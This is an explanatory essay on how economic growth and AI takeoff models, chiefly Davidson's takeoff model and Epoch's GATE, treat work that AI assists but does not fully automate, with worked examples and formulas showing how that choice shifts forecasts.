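# How AI growth and takeoff models count work done with AI assistance

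## Tasks, automation and assistance in models of growth

Forecasts of when AI will transform the economy often rest on growth models, sets of equations that describe how labor, machines and new ideas turn into output. Most growth models built for AI divide work into tasks and mark each task as one that AI can do or one that needs a person. The forecast date is the year when AI can do all the tasks, or some large share of them. Much of the work that people now do with AI is hard to put in either category.

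Suppose a programmer has to add a feature to a piece of software, which would take six hours by hand. With AI, the programmer spends half an hour describing the feature, the AI writes the code in a few minutes, and the programmer spends another hour and a half reading it, fixing two mistakes and rerunning the tests. The hours are invented, but the workflow is ordinary. The AI wrote nearly all of the code, but the feature could not have shipped without the programmer's two hours of work. A forecast that counts the task as automated would ignore those two hours, and one that counts it as not automated would ignore the four hours saved. Something in between seems right, but the modeler then has to decide what number to use and where it enters the equations.

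Here, an *automated task* is one that AI can do without human labor on it, under the model's stated conditions. An *assisted task* is one in which AI does part of the work and a person still spends time prompting, checking or correcting. The *assistance multiplier*, m, is the human time a task takes without AI divided by the human time it takes with AI, including checks and retries. For the programmer, m is 6 divided by 2, or 3.

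AI tools differ in how much of the work they do. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, followed more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. They distinguish tools that augment a stage of the work from tools that partly automate it. Autocomplete, which suggests code as the developer types, augments coding by making each hour of it more productive. An autonomous agent that writes a whole set of changes partly automates the work, because no one has to write that code but a person still has to review the changes before they go into the project.

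### How tasks combine into output

In a task-based model, the output of an economy (or of a research laboratory) combines the outputs of many tasks. The *elasticity of substitution*, written σ, measures how easily more of one task makes up for less of another. Kwa (2026), a researcher at the AI evaluation group METR, uses left and right shoes as an example of strong complements (σ near zero), since extra left shoes are worth very little. Kwa's example of substitutes is butter and margarine (σ well above one), since one can nearly replace the other.

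Growth models of AI usually set σ below one. For two tasks and σ = 0.5, the standard formula comes down to

$$Y = \frac{1}{1/Y_1 + 1/Y_2}$$

Suppose writing code and reviewing code each supply 10 units. Output is then 5. Multiplying the code writing by ten raises output to about 9.1. Even with infinite code writing, output is limited to 10, the amount of reviewing. *Past Automation and Future A.I* (Jones and Tonetti, 2026) calls tasks in such a model "weak links" because every task is essential, and an infinite quantity of some still leaves total output finite.

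Jones and Tonetti set σ to 0.5, citing studies of how capital substitutes for labor, which typically find values around there. They also note that the share of US business income that goes to computers has fallen since 2000, from about 4.3% to 3.0%, even though a chip today has about 50 million times as many transistors as in the 1970s. A low σ would produce this decline, because the price of the abundant input falls faster than its quantity grows. For software, Demirer and colleagues estimate an elasticity of 0.25 between what AI produces and the human effort that follows it. In their data, the full set of AI tools raised the number of code changes developers recorded by 180%, but the number of finished releases by only 30%.

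Kwa arrives at a higher value. Staff at the AI company Anthropic merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024, which Kwa argues is hard to reconcile with a σ below 0.5 between coding and other research work. A σ below 0.5 would mean that AI had sped up coding more than 23-fold and that staff now spent less than 17% of their time on it. This bound does not rule out values above one, at which slow tasks would hold research back much less. It also assumes that lines of code are a fair measure of output, and Kwa says they might not be, plausibly because AI writes wordier code, among other reasons.

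### Where the either/or came from

These models descend from one that the economist Joseph Zeira published in 1998. In it, labor performs each task until the task is automated, and from then on a unit of capital does what a unit of labor did. In 2019 Aghion, Jones and Jones pointed out in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth* that, in such a model, the growth rate and capital's share of income should both keep rising as machines take over more tasks, whereas both were fairly stable for most of the twentieth century. Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo had already proposed one solution, in which people invent new tasks about as fast as machines take over old ones.

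Aghion and colleagues offered another. They set σ below one and used William Baumol's 1967 observation that sectors with fast productivity growth tend to shrink as a share of the economy, while the share of slow ones rises. In their model, labor can earn about two-thirds of income even when machines do nearly every task, because the few tasks left to people are essential and expensive. As machines take over tasks, workers move into the remaining ones. If machines do a fraction β of the tasks, each remaining task gets L/(1−β) units of labor, where L is the whole workforce.

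Each task in this model uses either labor or capital. "This division is stark to keep the model simple," Aghion, Jones and Jones write, and they mention an alternative in which every good takes some mixture of the two and automation shifts the mixture toward capital. The programmer with the AI draft would fit naturally into that alternative. Forecasters mostly adopted the stark division. Tom Davidson's takeoff model draws on Aghion, Jones and Jones, according to the official *Description of the Full Takeoff Model*, and one of the newest models, *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026), still sorts research tasks into human-only and automatable.

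Jones and Tonetti's version looks more flexible, since capital and labor can both contribute to the same task. But their contributions simply add up:

$$Y_i = \psi_{k,i}K_i + \psi_{\ell,i}L_i$$

Here K and L are the capital and labor used on task i, and each ψ is the output per unit of that input. Because the formula is a plain sum, whichever input is cheaper per unit of output does the whole task. Adding capital doesn't raise the output of an hour of labor in this formula, although it did for the programmer.

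### More tasks, more AI per task, and help within a task

*GATE* (2025), a model of AI and the world economy by the research organization Epoch AI, distinguishes two margins of automation. The *extensive margin* is the share of tasks that AI can perform. The *intensive margin* is the amount of AI labor on tasks that AI already performs, which Epoch counts in "digital workers", the number of people it would take to do as much of the task. The programmer's employer would expand automation along the extensive margin by letting AI answer routine bug reports with nobody checking, and along the intensive margin by then paying for enough computing power to answer ten times as many reports.

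The programmer's four saved hours count neither as automation nor as the work of digital workers. The feature still needs a person, so it is not part of the automated share of tasks, and GATE includes digital workers only on tasks in that share.

The two margins also differ greatly in strength when σ is low. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* gives each its own parameter. A 1% improvement in technology raises the AI research input from a unit of computing power by η% and shrinks the human-only share of tasks by μ%. A high μ removes bottlenecks, while a high η is like adding more code in the two-task example above, where the gain soon runs out. Assistance removes part of a bottleneck by letting people get through the scarce tasks faster, so a model without it may be missing something fairly valuable.

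Sources define these terms differently. The review *AI and jobs* (2025) applies "intensive margin" to any gain in how efficiently workers or machines do their existing tasks. The programmer would count under that definition but not under Epoch's.

Assistance is also easily confused with complementarity, because both make workers more productive. *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (Jones, 2026) observes that computers invert matrices very quickly, but people must still decide which matrix to invert. Faster inversion makes a good decision more valuable without reducing the time it takes to decide. Jones and Tonetti say explicitly that better computers can raise a worker's productivity and wage through other tasks, but do not make labor better at a task it performs alone. A low σ, or a wage that rises with automation, therefore doesn't show that a model includes assistance. Assistance would appear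 as fewer human hours on the same task.

*Economics of Human and AI Collaboration* (Li, Aboutorabi and colleagues, 2026) argues that assistance can last, and so belongs in long-run models. It finds that good accuracy from an AI system is often cheap but near-perfect accuracy can cost orders of magnitude more, so a firm that minimizes costs will often automate only part of a task and keep people for the rest. The argument is calibrated on computer vision, where the data on costs are good. It is less clear whether it applies to language models that improve every few months, since a cost that is prohibitive for one firm today may be a routine expense for an AI developer with millions of customers. The paper also finds that wide deployment favors much fuller automation.

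### From an automated share to a speed-up

The *automated share*, f, is the fraction of tasks that a model counts as automated, usually weighted by economic value. *Uplift* is the factor by which AI raises the output of a whole workforce, such as a laboratory's engineers. The simplest rule that connects them appears in METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026):

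$$\text{speed-up} = \frac{1}{1-f}$$

If a project needs ten equally large tasks done and AI takes over five of them, the automated fraction f is 0.5. The ten people who were working on the tasks move to the remaining five, two to each, and the project runs twice as fast. In general, the speed-up is 1/(1 − f). It is 10 at f = 0.9 and 100 at f = 0.99, so most of the acceleration comes from automating the last few tasks. METR put f for AI research at between 0.25 and 0.5 in January 2026, which corresponds to a speed-up of between 1.33 and 2.

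The rule holds only if the automated tasks run so much faster than the manual ones that they never hold anything up, and if people can move freely between tasks. If the five people whose tasks AI took over could do nothing else, and no task could substitute for another, the project would not speed up at all. The rule is conservative in another respect, because METR deliberately assumes no substitution between tasks (σ = 0). With σ = 0.5 and unlimited machine output, Jones and Tonetti's formula for equally productive workers gives a speed-up of 4 when f = 0.5.

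The same arithmetic is familiar from computing. *The Novelty Bottleneck* (2026) identifies it with Amdahl's law of 1967, which says that if N processors share a fraction p of a job, the speed-up is

$$\frac{1}{(1-p) + p/N}$$

and can never pass 1/(1−p). Put the assistance multiplier in place of N and the formula covers assisted work too. Say that feature-writing is half of the programmer's job and m is 3. The speed-up on the whole job is 1/(0.5 + 0.5/3), or 1.5. A modeler who counted feature-writing as automated would get 2, and one who counted it as not automated would get 1.

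This is also why a large multiplier on one kind of task does not mean an equally large uplift. Kwa's example is Anthropic's eightfold rise in code. If coding took half of a researcher's time before AI, σ is 1, and AI helps with nothing else, then eight times the code means about 2.8 times the research output (the square root of 8).

### Why the count affects the date

In these models, the current value of f helps determine its future value, so a miscount matters more than it would if f only described the present. The current value affects the future one through *effective compute*, which is computing power multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms that use it. If a new training method produces an equally capable AI with half the computing power, effective compute has doubled.

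METR's model has the simplest version of the loop. More effective compute makes AI more capable, which raises f. A higher f concentrates the human researchers on fewer tasks, so research labor enters the equations as L/(1−f). Raising f from 0.5 to 0.75 therefore has the same effect as doubling the research staff. More research makes algorithms more efficient, which raises effective compute and, in turn, f. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) describes how such a loop can compound, with each software advance speeding up a larger part of the research that leads to the next. It lists hard-to-automate tasks among the things that could slow the loop. Epoch and Davidson add a loop through the economy, in which automation raises output and some of the extra output pays for more AI.

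The three ways of counting the programmer therefore produce different forecasts. A speed-up of 1.5 this year leads to more algorithmic progress by next year than a speed-up of 1, and less than a speed-up of 2. The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) illustrates the possible effect on forecasts. It put the full automation of coding about three to five years later than the group's previous models had, in significant part because the group had lowered its estimate of how much AI speeds up research before full automation, when most AI work is assisted work.

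METR's model is less sensitive to the starting point. The current value of f has only a modest effect on when AI research becomes 99% automated, and how quickly f responds to effective compute matters considerably more. A counting rule can change both. If assisted tasks get partial credit, f starts higher than under a strict rule and has less room to rise.

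## What counts as an automated task in Davidson's takeoff model

Davidson (2023), in *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds*, estimates how long it will take to get from AI that could automate 20% of cognitive tasks to AI that could automate all of them. The estimate comes from a simulation, the Full Takeoff Model, in which nearly everything depends on the share of tasks automated. Davidson defines that share strictly, and on the plainest reading, a task doesn't count as automated if a person must check an AI's draft. Assisted work still affects the results, because much of the evidence behind the model's parameters doesn't separate automation from assistance.

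### From training runs to automated tasks

The model starts with the largest AI training run in the world at a given time. The effective compute of that run is a product of three quantities:

$$\text{effective compute} = \text{dollars spent} \times \text{FLOP per dollar} \times \text{software efficiency}$$

A FLOP is a single arithmetic operation on a computer. Davidson measures software efficiency against 2020 algorithms, so a run of 10^32 effective FLOP would have taken 10^32 operations with those algorithms.

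In the summary that the grantmaker Open Philanthropy published, the best guess is that AI can perform 20% of cognitive tasks with a training run of 10^32 effective FLOP and all of them with a run of 10^36. The distance between these two points is the *effective compute gap* (Davidson calls it the "effective FLOP gap"). Here it is four orders of magnitude, a factor of 10,000, though Davidson considers anything from one to eight plausible. The model interpolates between the two points, as he explains in *What a compute centric framework says about AI takeoff*. It also assumes that the distance from about 1% to 20% is half the gap, which puts 1% at 10^30. The largest run that Davidson knew of in July 2022 was about 3 × 10^24.

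The gap describes how far apart tasks are in difficulty for AI, and the evidence on it is thin. Davidson's longer *Takeoff speeds report* extrapolates from how language models improve on different benchmarks, which suggests about five orders of magnitude, and from how human IQ varies with brain size, which suggests two or three. Scott Alexander, in *Davidson on takeoff speeds*, attributes the estimate to "a lot of hand-wavy considerations". In *Takeoff speed report, reviewer questions*, a reviewer who seems to have read a draft objects that several of these figures are lower bounds, and that one should take the largest lower bound rather than average them. If so, the gap may well be wider than four orders of magnitude.

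The automated share then enters three production functions, which *Description of the Full Takeoff Model* lists as goods and services, hardware research and software research. The simplest version, for software research, is

$$I = L^{1-f}\,C^{f}$$

where I is the research input, L the number of human researchers, C the effective compute that runs AI researchers, and f the automated share. At f = 0 only people matter, and at f = 1 only AI does. The full model makes it harder for one task to substitute for another. It also reserves a fixed share of tasks for equipment, or, in software research, for the computers that run experiments.

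Compute grows much faster than the human workforce, so a higher f means faster growth. In the *Takeoff speeds report*, human inputs to software research grow at 25% a year once investors take AI seriously, and effective compute grows at about 100%. AI contributes f times 100%, so it overtakes the human contribution when f reaches about 25%.

Better software makes the largest training run more effective, so AI automates more tasks, and it lets more copies of the AI work on tasks already automated. Neither effect makes a person faster at the tasks people still do. L is a headcount, so an hour of research with an AI assistant adds as much to it as an hour without one.

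### What "could readily automate" requires

Davidson describes the automated share as the percentage of cognitive tasks that AI "could readily automate". His summary for Open Philanthropy defines a cognitive task as any part of a workflow that someone could in principle do remotely or that the human brain does. This includes a good deal of manual work. For example, a plumber performs cognitive tasks when looking at a leak and deciding how to fix it, and only the purely physical part of the repair is excluded.

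Each task's weight is its share of what people earned in 2020, calculated by multiplying the hours each person spent on the task by their hourly pay. The fixed year matters because automation tends to make a task less valuable, as it did with growing food. If the weights changed every year, a task worth 5% of the economy could fall to 1% after AI took it over, and the automated share would fall with it.

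"Readily" adds two conditions. It must be profitable for organizations to do the engineering and rearrange their workflows so that AI can do the task, and they must be able to finish within a year if they make it a priority. They don't need to have made these changes, so a task can count toward the automated share while everyone who did it in 2020 still does it by hand. Davidson values the 20% milestone at about $10 trillion a year in world output, assuming organizations deploy AI wherever it is profitable.

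He also distinguishes AI that can *perform* a task from AI that can *automate* it. AI can perform a task once a single copy can do it, but can automate the task only when there is enough computing power to run copies in place of every human who does it. If people write a billion emails a day, for example, AI has to be able to write more than a billion equally good ones. The distinction makes less than a year's difference to the results, because in the model there is usually plenty of computing power to run an AI by the time anyone can train it.

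The programmer in the earlier example spends two hours on a feature with AI's help. If the task is to ship the feature, AI can't automate it under the natural reading of "replace", because the programmer is still needed. But two passages in the *Takeoff speeds report* make this less clear.

The first concerns how much human help is acceptable. AI can readily perform a task if people need to do only a relatively small amount of work restructuring workflows and "generating suitable inputs", but not if they need to do a lot. In context, this seems to mean the one-off work of setting the AI up. But the half hour the programmer spends writing instructions is also work on inputs, and it recurs with every feature. The definition has no explicit limit on recurring work.

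The second is a footnote that asks readers to think of tasks as the lowest-level subtasks, so that the question of partly performing a task doesn't arise. On that reading, writing the code could count as automated even if checking it does not, provided the two are separable. Describing the feature to an AI is still hard to account for. Almost nobody earned money by writing prompts in 2020, so prompting has almost no weight, and the hours people now spend on it would hardly reduce the automated share. Davidson doesn't work through this case, so this is an inference from the weighting rule.

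Davidson's model counts some tools that people use throughout the day, such as calculators and spreadsheets, as automation. He assumes that computers already did a small percentage of software development tasks at the start of the model's simulation, and he considers the percentage small because developers spend little on such tools compared with salaries. By the same method, a coding assistant that takes up 2% of a company's development budget would count as automating 2% of the work, even if it saved the programmers half their time.

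### How much output rises

Suppose AI automates a share x of tasks, and the people who did them move to the remaining tasks. Total output then rises by a factor of at least 1/(1−x). It rises by only this minimum, which matches METR's speed-up rule, if AI does just enough on its own tasks to keep up with the increased output on the others.

AI can do far more than keep up, since nothing stops its owners from running more copies. The maximum comes from letting AI's output on its tasks go to infinity. It depends on a parameter ρ, which is negative and governs how strongly the scarce tasks hold back the rest. The summary for Open Philanthropy has the two bounds as

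$$\frac{1}{1-x} \;\le\; \text{output multiplier} \;\le\; \left(\frac{1}{1-x}\right)^{1 - 1/\rho}$$

Davidson's best guess is ρ = −0.5, which makes the exponent 3. The corresponding elasticity of substitution, σ = 1/(1−ρ), is about 0.67. Jones and Tonetti use 0.5, which would make the exponent 2.

The exponent follows from the standard production function, in which total output is the sum of each task's output to the power ρ, all raised to the power 1/ρ. Because ρ is negative, a task with infinite output contributes zero to the sum. What is left is a share 1−x of tasks, each with L/(1−x) workers:

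$$Y = \left[(1-x)\left(\frac{L}{1-x}\right)^{\rho}\right]^{1/\rho} = L\,(1-x)^{1/\rho - 1}$$

With ρ = −0.5, this is L/(1−x)³.

| Share of tasks automated | Minimum multiplier | Maximum multiplier |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 1.25 | 1.95 |
| 50% | 2 | 8 |
| 75% | 4 | 64 |

These figures leave out physical capital. Davidson's "wild guess" is that if AI automated all cognitive tasks and could be copied without limit, but there was no new equipment, world output would rise about sixfold and hardware research would progress about a hundred times faster. The research multiplier also describes only the initial jump in pace, because new ideas get harder to find.

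There is no assistance multiplier in these bounds, but the same production function implies what one would do. If people do a share x of tasks m times as fast, and divide their time so as to get the most output, then with ρ = −0.5 output rises by

$$\left[(1-x) + x\,m^{-1/3}\right]^{-3}$$

This formula follows from Davidson's assumptions but doesn't appear in his report. As m grows without limit, it approaches his maximum, 1/(1−x)³, because a task that takes no human time is effectively automated. With half of all tasks assisted and m = 3, output rises by a factor of about 1.65. Counting those tasks as automated would give a multiplier between 2 and 8, depending on how many copies of the AI are running, while leaving them out would give 1. Treating assisted tasks as automated is therefore riskier here than with METR's rule, where the same mistake gives 2.

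### Revenue as evidence of automation

Davidson infers the model's starting value for the automated share from what people pay for AI. Estimates of the AI market ranged from $10 billion to $100 billion a year. World output is about $100 trillion a year, and about half of it goes to human labor, so 1% of that labor is worth about $500 billion. He concludes that AI could readily automate less than 1% of cognitive tasks. He says he doesn't know how reliable the market estimates are, and that AI may add more to output than its market size.

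Market size doesn't distinguish automation from assistance, because a company's spending on a coding tool counts as AI revenue whether the tool replaces a programmer or saves one an hour a day. Under the strict definition, revenue from assistants shouldn't count, so the true share would be even lower. But revenue probably understates what AI contributes, because customers usually pay less than a tool is worth to them. If a programmer's time costs $100 an hour, four saved hours are worth $400, and the AI that saved them might cost a few dollars. AI's value would reach $500 billion, the figure that stands for 1%, if it were only five times the highest market estimate. So "less than 1%" looks safe as a statement about automation in 2023, but less safe as a statement about how much AI was already contributing.

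This inference limits which scenarios the model includes. Davidson ran a Monte Carlo analysis of 10,000 simulations with randomly drawn parameters. Whenever a draw implied that AI could already automate more than 1% of the economy or more than 5% of AI research and development, the program kept the training requirement for full automation and redrew the other parameters.

Suppose a draw puts full automation at 10^29 effective FLOP, with a gap of four orders of magnitude. The 20% threshold is then 10^25 and the 1% threshold is 10^23. Developers had passed the 1% threshold by 2022, so the program rejects the draw. With a gap of two orders of magnitude, the 1% threshold is 10^26 and the program accepts the draw. The rule mostly removes wide gaps, lowering the median from 4 orders of magnitude to 3.3.

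The same concern determined the shape of the curve below 20%. In the *Takeoff speeds report*, Davidson's actual best guess is that getting from 1% to 20% takes about as much additional effective compute as getting from 20% to 100%, or more. He assumed half as much because the larger figure would often imply that existing AI could add far more than $500 billion a year to the economy, which seemed inconsistent with the revenue figures.

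If Davidson had given partial credit for assisted work and set the limits at, say, 3% and 15%, he would have ruled out fewer of the wide gaps. A wider gap makes takeoff longer, but it also brings full automation sooner if the requirement for full automation stays the same, because AI starts to speed up research at a lower level of capability.

### Partial automation and extra thinking time

Davidson comes closest to discussing assisted work when he considers jobs that AI can only partly do. His example in the *Takeoff speeds report* is giving a presentation, which includes learning about the topic, planning the talk, writing it, checking for errors and delivering it. An AI might be able to write the presentation from a plan, but only if someone produces the plan in a suitable format. If fitting AI into a job is hard enough, organizations won't use it there until it can do nearly the whole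 job.

Davidson illustrates the consequence with an example in which there are 100 low-level tasks and each job requires 90 of them. Partly automating a job becomes practical only when AI can do 80 of its 90 tasks. If AI learns the tasks in random order, all the jobs reach that point at about the same time, when AI is already close to doing everything. Significant partial automation then comes only shortly before full automation, so the effective compute gap is small. Davidson gives this argument a weight of 4 out of 5, the same weight he gives the differences between benchmarks. The one-year limit in the definition of "readily" strengthens the argument, because it leaves little time to redesign a job around what AI can do.

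The argument looks weaker now than it did in 2023. Language models accept plans in ordinary prose, and the developers whom Demirer, Musolff and Yang tracked on GitHub used AI for part of the job and did the rest themselves. This suggests that people can fit AI into existing work before it can do nearly everything, which weakens the case for a small gap. It doesn't show that AI could readily automate 20% of tasks, since someone still has to review the code.

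The reviewer in *Takeoff speed report, reviewer questions* objects to using a smaller gap as a stand-in for slow changes to workflows. A smaller gap and slow workflow changes both make takeoff shorter, but they can lead to very different paths. Technology can improve ever faster without limit only if the delay between inventing something and using it shrinks toward zero, and a smaller gap doesn't capture what happens if some delay always remains. Human checking could be such a delay. If a person has to spend an hour checking each AI-written change to a training algorithm, the research can't go faster than people can check the changes.

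AI can also make up for a smaller training run by using more computing power on each task. Davidson's summary for Open Philanthropy cites an OpenAI finding that generating 100 solutions to a math problem and picking the best improved results as much as making the model 30 times larger. He expects a large surplus of computing power for such methods, enough to run about 10 trillion copies of an AI that can do every cognitive task by the time anyone trains one. In one of his examples, developers stop at a training run of 10^34 and run the weaker AI with computing power that could run 100 billion fully capable AIs. They might get the output of a billion fully capable AIs, long before a run of 10^36 is feasible. Davidson thinks this could reduce the training run needed for full automation by one to three orders of magnitude, and possibly more.

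The reviewer found that this trade was switched off in the model and considered that a serious omission, because developers would surely make the trade in practice. Davidson's published summary lists the cap on the trade among the seven most important parameters for takeoff speed.

Because of this trade, whether a task counts as automated depends on who checks the AI's work. An AI that writes ten versions of a feature, runs the tests on each and submits the best one has used extra computing power to do a task that was otherwise beyond it, and the task can count as automated. If a programmer reads the ten versions and picks one, the task is only assisted, even if choosing takes just five minutes.

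### The wake-up trigger

In Davidson's model, investment grows at an ordinary pace until the world "wakes up" to the economic potential of AI. After that, the share of the world's chips in the largest training run triples every year until it reaches a cap. Human labor and equipment for hardware research grow at 17% a year instead of 4%, and human labor for software research grows at 25% instead of 20%.

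Wake-up happens when AI can readily automate a certain share of tasks, but the summary published by Open Philanthropy has two figures for that share. The main text has 6%, which Davidson calls his current best guess, and a footnote on the model's finer details has 3%. The published results probably use 6%, and the 3% may be left over from an earlier version.

The wake-up trigger stands in for how investors behave. Davidson mentions two possible causes of the surge in spending, AI companies reinvesting their revenue and impressive demonstrations attracting outside money, but models neither in detail. An assistant that needs constant supervision, such as a coding tool, can earn billions and persuade investors to pay for a much larger training run, even though it adds nothing to the automated share in the strict sense. Modelers who apply the definition strictly will therefore tend to put wake-up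 too late, unless they also lower the trigger. *Takeoff speeds update crunch time*, a later update of the model, treats wake-up as the start of a "crunch time" that the world may already be entering.

### New tasks, neighboring tasks and faster people

The model uses a fixed list of tasks, though Davidson acknowledges that people may invent new ones. AI that can do everything on the 2020 list may still be unable to do the new tasks. In the *Takeoff speeds report*, he replies that a new task is really a new use of an old task that AI can't do yet. The model already makes those old tasks more important as automation proceeds, and a lower ρ would strengthen the effect. He likes this answer but still worries that a fixed list is misleading.

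Another objection is that AI will make entirely new workflows possible. Davidson responds by *raising* ρ, treating the new workflows as extra output on tasks that AI already does. Assisted work could justify lowering ρ, because checking AI output is a growing human task, or raising it, because AI makes extra drafts practical. Changing ρ also affects every other task in the model, so it is an imprecise way to represent checking.

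Davidson also concedes that automating one task often standardizes the work around it, which makes the next task easier to automate. In the model, however, whether AI can do a task depends only on the size of the largest training run. He thinks including this effect would make very fast and very slow takeoffs both somewhat less likely, but that the effect is small compared with his uncertainty about the training requirements. It might be larger for assisted tasks, because a company that has written clear specifications and automatic tests so that its programmers can work with AI has already done much of what it would need to let the AI work alone.

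The model assumes that people move to other tasks as soon as AI takes over their old ones. Davidson notes in his summary for Open Philanthropy that this assumption matters most when AI takes over whole jobs, and less when it takes over part of a job and the worker continues with the rest. Widespread AI assistance would make the assumption more realistic, since a programmer who saves four hours can start on another feature the same afternoon.

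Doubling the number of researchers does not double progress, because some of them duplicate each other's work and some steps have to wait for others. Davidson's rough guess is that doubling research effort multiplies its effect by about 1.6. *Review report of Davidson on takeoff speeds 2023* questions whether this penalty should apply when each existing researcher gets an "incredibly smart and powerful assistant" instead of more colleagues. The doubt is reasonable, because if assistants let the same people work twice as fast without getting in each other's way, the effect could be closer to 2. The model gives AI that works on its own a tenfold productivity bonus for thinking faster than people, but it gives no such bonus to people who work faster because of AI.

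One of Davidson's alternative measures, cognitive output, would capture assistance if someone could observe that output directly. The *Takeoff speeds report* defines it as the number of remote human workers needed, without AI, to produce what people and AI now produce together. By that measure, the programmer counts as three people while working on the feature, and nobody has to decide whether the AI or the programmer did the work. However, the model calculates cognitive output as L^(1−f) C^f, so it includes the programmer's gain only if the task counts toward f.

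## What counts as an automated task in Epoch's GATE model

*GATE* borrows the effective compute gap from Davidson but defines automation with a few equations, which leave much less room for interpretation. Davidson defines automation in words, and readers can disagree about how much prompting his definition permits. In GATE, AI either supplies extra workers for a task or contributes nothing to it, so the model does not represent assisted work.

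### From compute to the automated share

GATE places all economically useful tasks, including physical ones, on a line from 0 to 1, ordered by how much effective compute AI needs to do them. Epoch AI doesn't name the tasks or take a position on which come first, so readers can't look up where writing software falls on the line.

The automated share f depends on C, the effective compute of the largest training run, adjusted upward because AI can also do more when it runs for longer:

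$$f = \begin{cases} f_0 & \text{if } C \le C_0 \\[4pt] f_0 + (1-f_0)\,\dfrac{\log (C/C_0)}{\log (C_1/C_0)} & \text{if } C_0 < C \le C_1 \\[4pt] 1 & \text{if } C > C_1 \end{cases}$$

Here f₀ is the automated share of tasks at the start of the simulation, C₀ is the compute at which AI begins to automate new tasks, and C₁ is the compute at which it can do all tasks. By default, f₀ is 10% and C₁ is 10^36.5 effective FLOP. The default gap between C₀ and C₁ puts C₀ at about 10^30.6 effective FLOP. Between C₀ and C₁, each tenfold increase in compute adds about 15 percentage points to the automated share.

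Below C₀, the automated share f is constant. The simulation starts in 2025 with a largest training run of 5 × 10^25, which the adjustment for longer running raises to about 1.6 × 10^28. Compute therefore has to grow more than 200-fold before f starts to rise. Even if AI became a much better assistant in the meantime, f would still be 10%.

### Just below the threshold and just above it

The output of each task, Y_i, comes from L_i human workers and N_i "digital workers":

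$$Y_i = \begin{cases} L_i + N_i & \text{if } i \le f \\ L_i & \text{if } i > f \end{cases}$$

A separate constraint sets the compute for running AI to zero on every task beyond f. Without it, compute used on those tasks would be wasted, since N_i doesn't appear in the second line.

Suppose AI can do 40% of tasks, and 1,000 people work on each of two tasks, one at 0.39 on the line and one at 0.41. If the economy also runs 5,000 digital workers on the first task, that task's output is 6,000. Replacing the 1,000 people with 1,000 more digital workers wouldn't change the output, because the two kinds of worker are perfect substitutes. In GATE, the second task's output is 1,000, however good AI is at parts of it. If that task is writing software features and the assistance multiplier m is 3, the 1,000 people could in practice do the work of 3,000.

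A slightly larger training run then moves f to 0.42. The second task no longer needs anybody, although the AI has hardly changed. By default, people in GATE can switch tasks freely and spread evenly over the tasks that AI can't do, so all 1,000 leave. The two hours that the programmer spent on each feature drop straight to zero, without first shrinking to one hour or ten minutes.

GATE also has a setting in which people can't switch tasks. Some of them then share a task with AI, but the formula only adds the two outputs together. Nobody checks anybody's work, and an hour of human labor produces the same amount as before. (With this and two other cautious settings switched on, Epoch AI's *AI and explosive growth redux* still has world output growing at 12% a year when AI can do 40% of tasks.)

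To represent assisted work, the second line would need something like m × L_i. Epoch doesn't consider this case, but we can estimate the effect of the missing term with GATE's production function. Suppose people do half of all tasks three times as fast and divide their time to maximize output. With the default elasticity of substitution (about 0.6) and a fixed stock of other capital, output rises by a factor of about 1.38. If these tasks are above the threshold, GATE leaves output unchanged. If they are below it, output rises by a factor of between 1.57 and 3.14, depending on how many digital workers the economy can run.

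In many growth models, a modeler could include AI assistance by raising total factor productivity, the general efficiency with which an economy turns inputs into output. GATE holds total factor productivity constant, so AI can affect output only by adding digital workers.

The economists Seth Benzell and Andrey Fradkin give a real example of the problem in a podcast episode about GATE, *Techno-prophets try macroeconomics*. Fradkin describes transcribing the podcast as a solved task, but concedes that he still sometimes corrects the transcript. If transcription lies below the threshold, the model leaves out those corrections. He adds that without the software the podcast would probably have no transcript. Since GATE measures digital workers in human equivalents, it would count workers whom nobody would have hired.

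### Buying capability with running costs

As in Davidson's model, AI can make up for a smaller training run with more computing power on each task. The number of digital workers on a task is the compute spent on running them, C_i, divided by the compute that each one needs, R_i. With the default parameters,

$$N_i = \frac{C_i}{R_i}, \qquad R_i = \max\left(1,\ \frac{C^*_i}{C_T}\right)^{2} \times 10^{\,15+9i}$$

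where C_T is the largest training run and C*_i is the training run at which AI can do task i at the lowest running cost. The last factor is that lowest cost in FLOP per year, and it rises by nine orders of magnitude from the easiest task to the hardest. The squared factor is the penalty for using a model that is too small. If the task calls for ten times the training that the model had, each digital worker costs 100 times as much to run. The penalty can't exceed 100,000, so a task that calls for more than about 316 times the actual training is out of reach.

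GATE starts with hardware that performs 10^18 operations a year per dollar of purchase price. At that price, a digital worker on the task at 0.41 needs about $5 of hardware if the model is large enough, and about $490,000 if the task has only just become automatable. Better chips and algorithms would lower both figures by the time f reached 0.41. The penalty makes the jump at the threshold less abrupt, because AI labor on a newly automated task is expensive at first and becomes cheaper as training runs grow.

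These requirements are all measured in computing power. Epoch notes that combining many outputs works especially well when software can verify the solutions automatically. If a person has to pick the right solution, R_i excludes that person's time, and GATE would still count the task as automated.

Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher who reviewed a draft, asks in Epoch AI's *Comments from Ryan* whether including the compute for running AI makes any difference to the model. It makes a large difference to what counts as automated. The factor of 316 is equivalent to 2.5 orders of magnitude of training, or about 38 percentage points of f on the rising part of the curve. With a training run of 10^33, f is about 85%, but it would be about 47% if AI could do only the tasks its training fully covers. The size of the effect on growth is less clear, since the extra tasks are also the most expensive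 to automate.

The economist Ben Golub, in a review published by Epoch AI, wants a clearer justification for GATE's tradeoff between training and running models. He points out that the largest models usually cost the most per token (a word or piece of a word), while in GATE a larger model makes digital workers cheaper. Both could be true if a larger model needs far fewer tokens to finish a task, which Golub suggests may be what Epoch has in mind.

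### How assistance can enter through the calibration

Epoch gives two slightly different explanations for the initial share of 10%, which Benzell complains seems to come from nowhere. Epoch's documentation says the figure matches the share of world output that currently goes to running compute. The more technical explanation uses an older figure for compute's share, about 0.1% of world output by the 2000s, and adds Acemoglu and Restrepo's estimate that automation changed the task content of production by about 10% between 1987 and 2017.

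Only 0.1% of output could correspond to 10% of tasks because the low elasticity of substitution makes abundant tasks cheap. In a simplified version of the calculation, the two figures agree if each automated task gets about 700 times as much labor as each of the others. That is plausible for tasks like arithmetic, which computers do in quantities that no human workforce could match.

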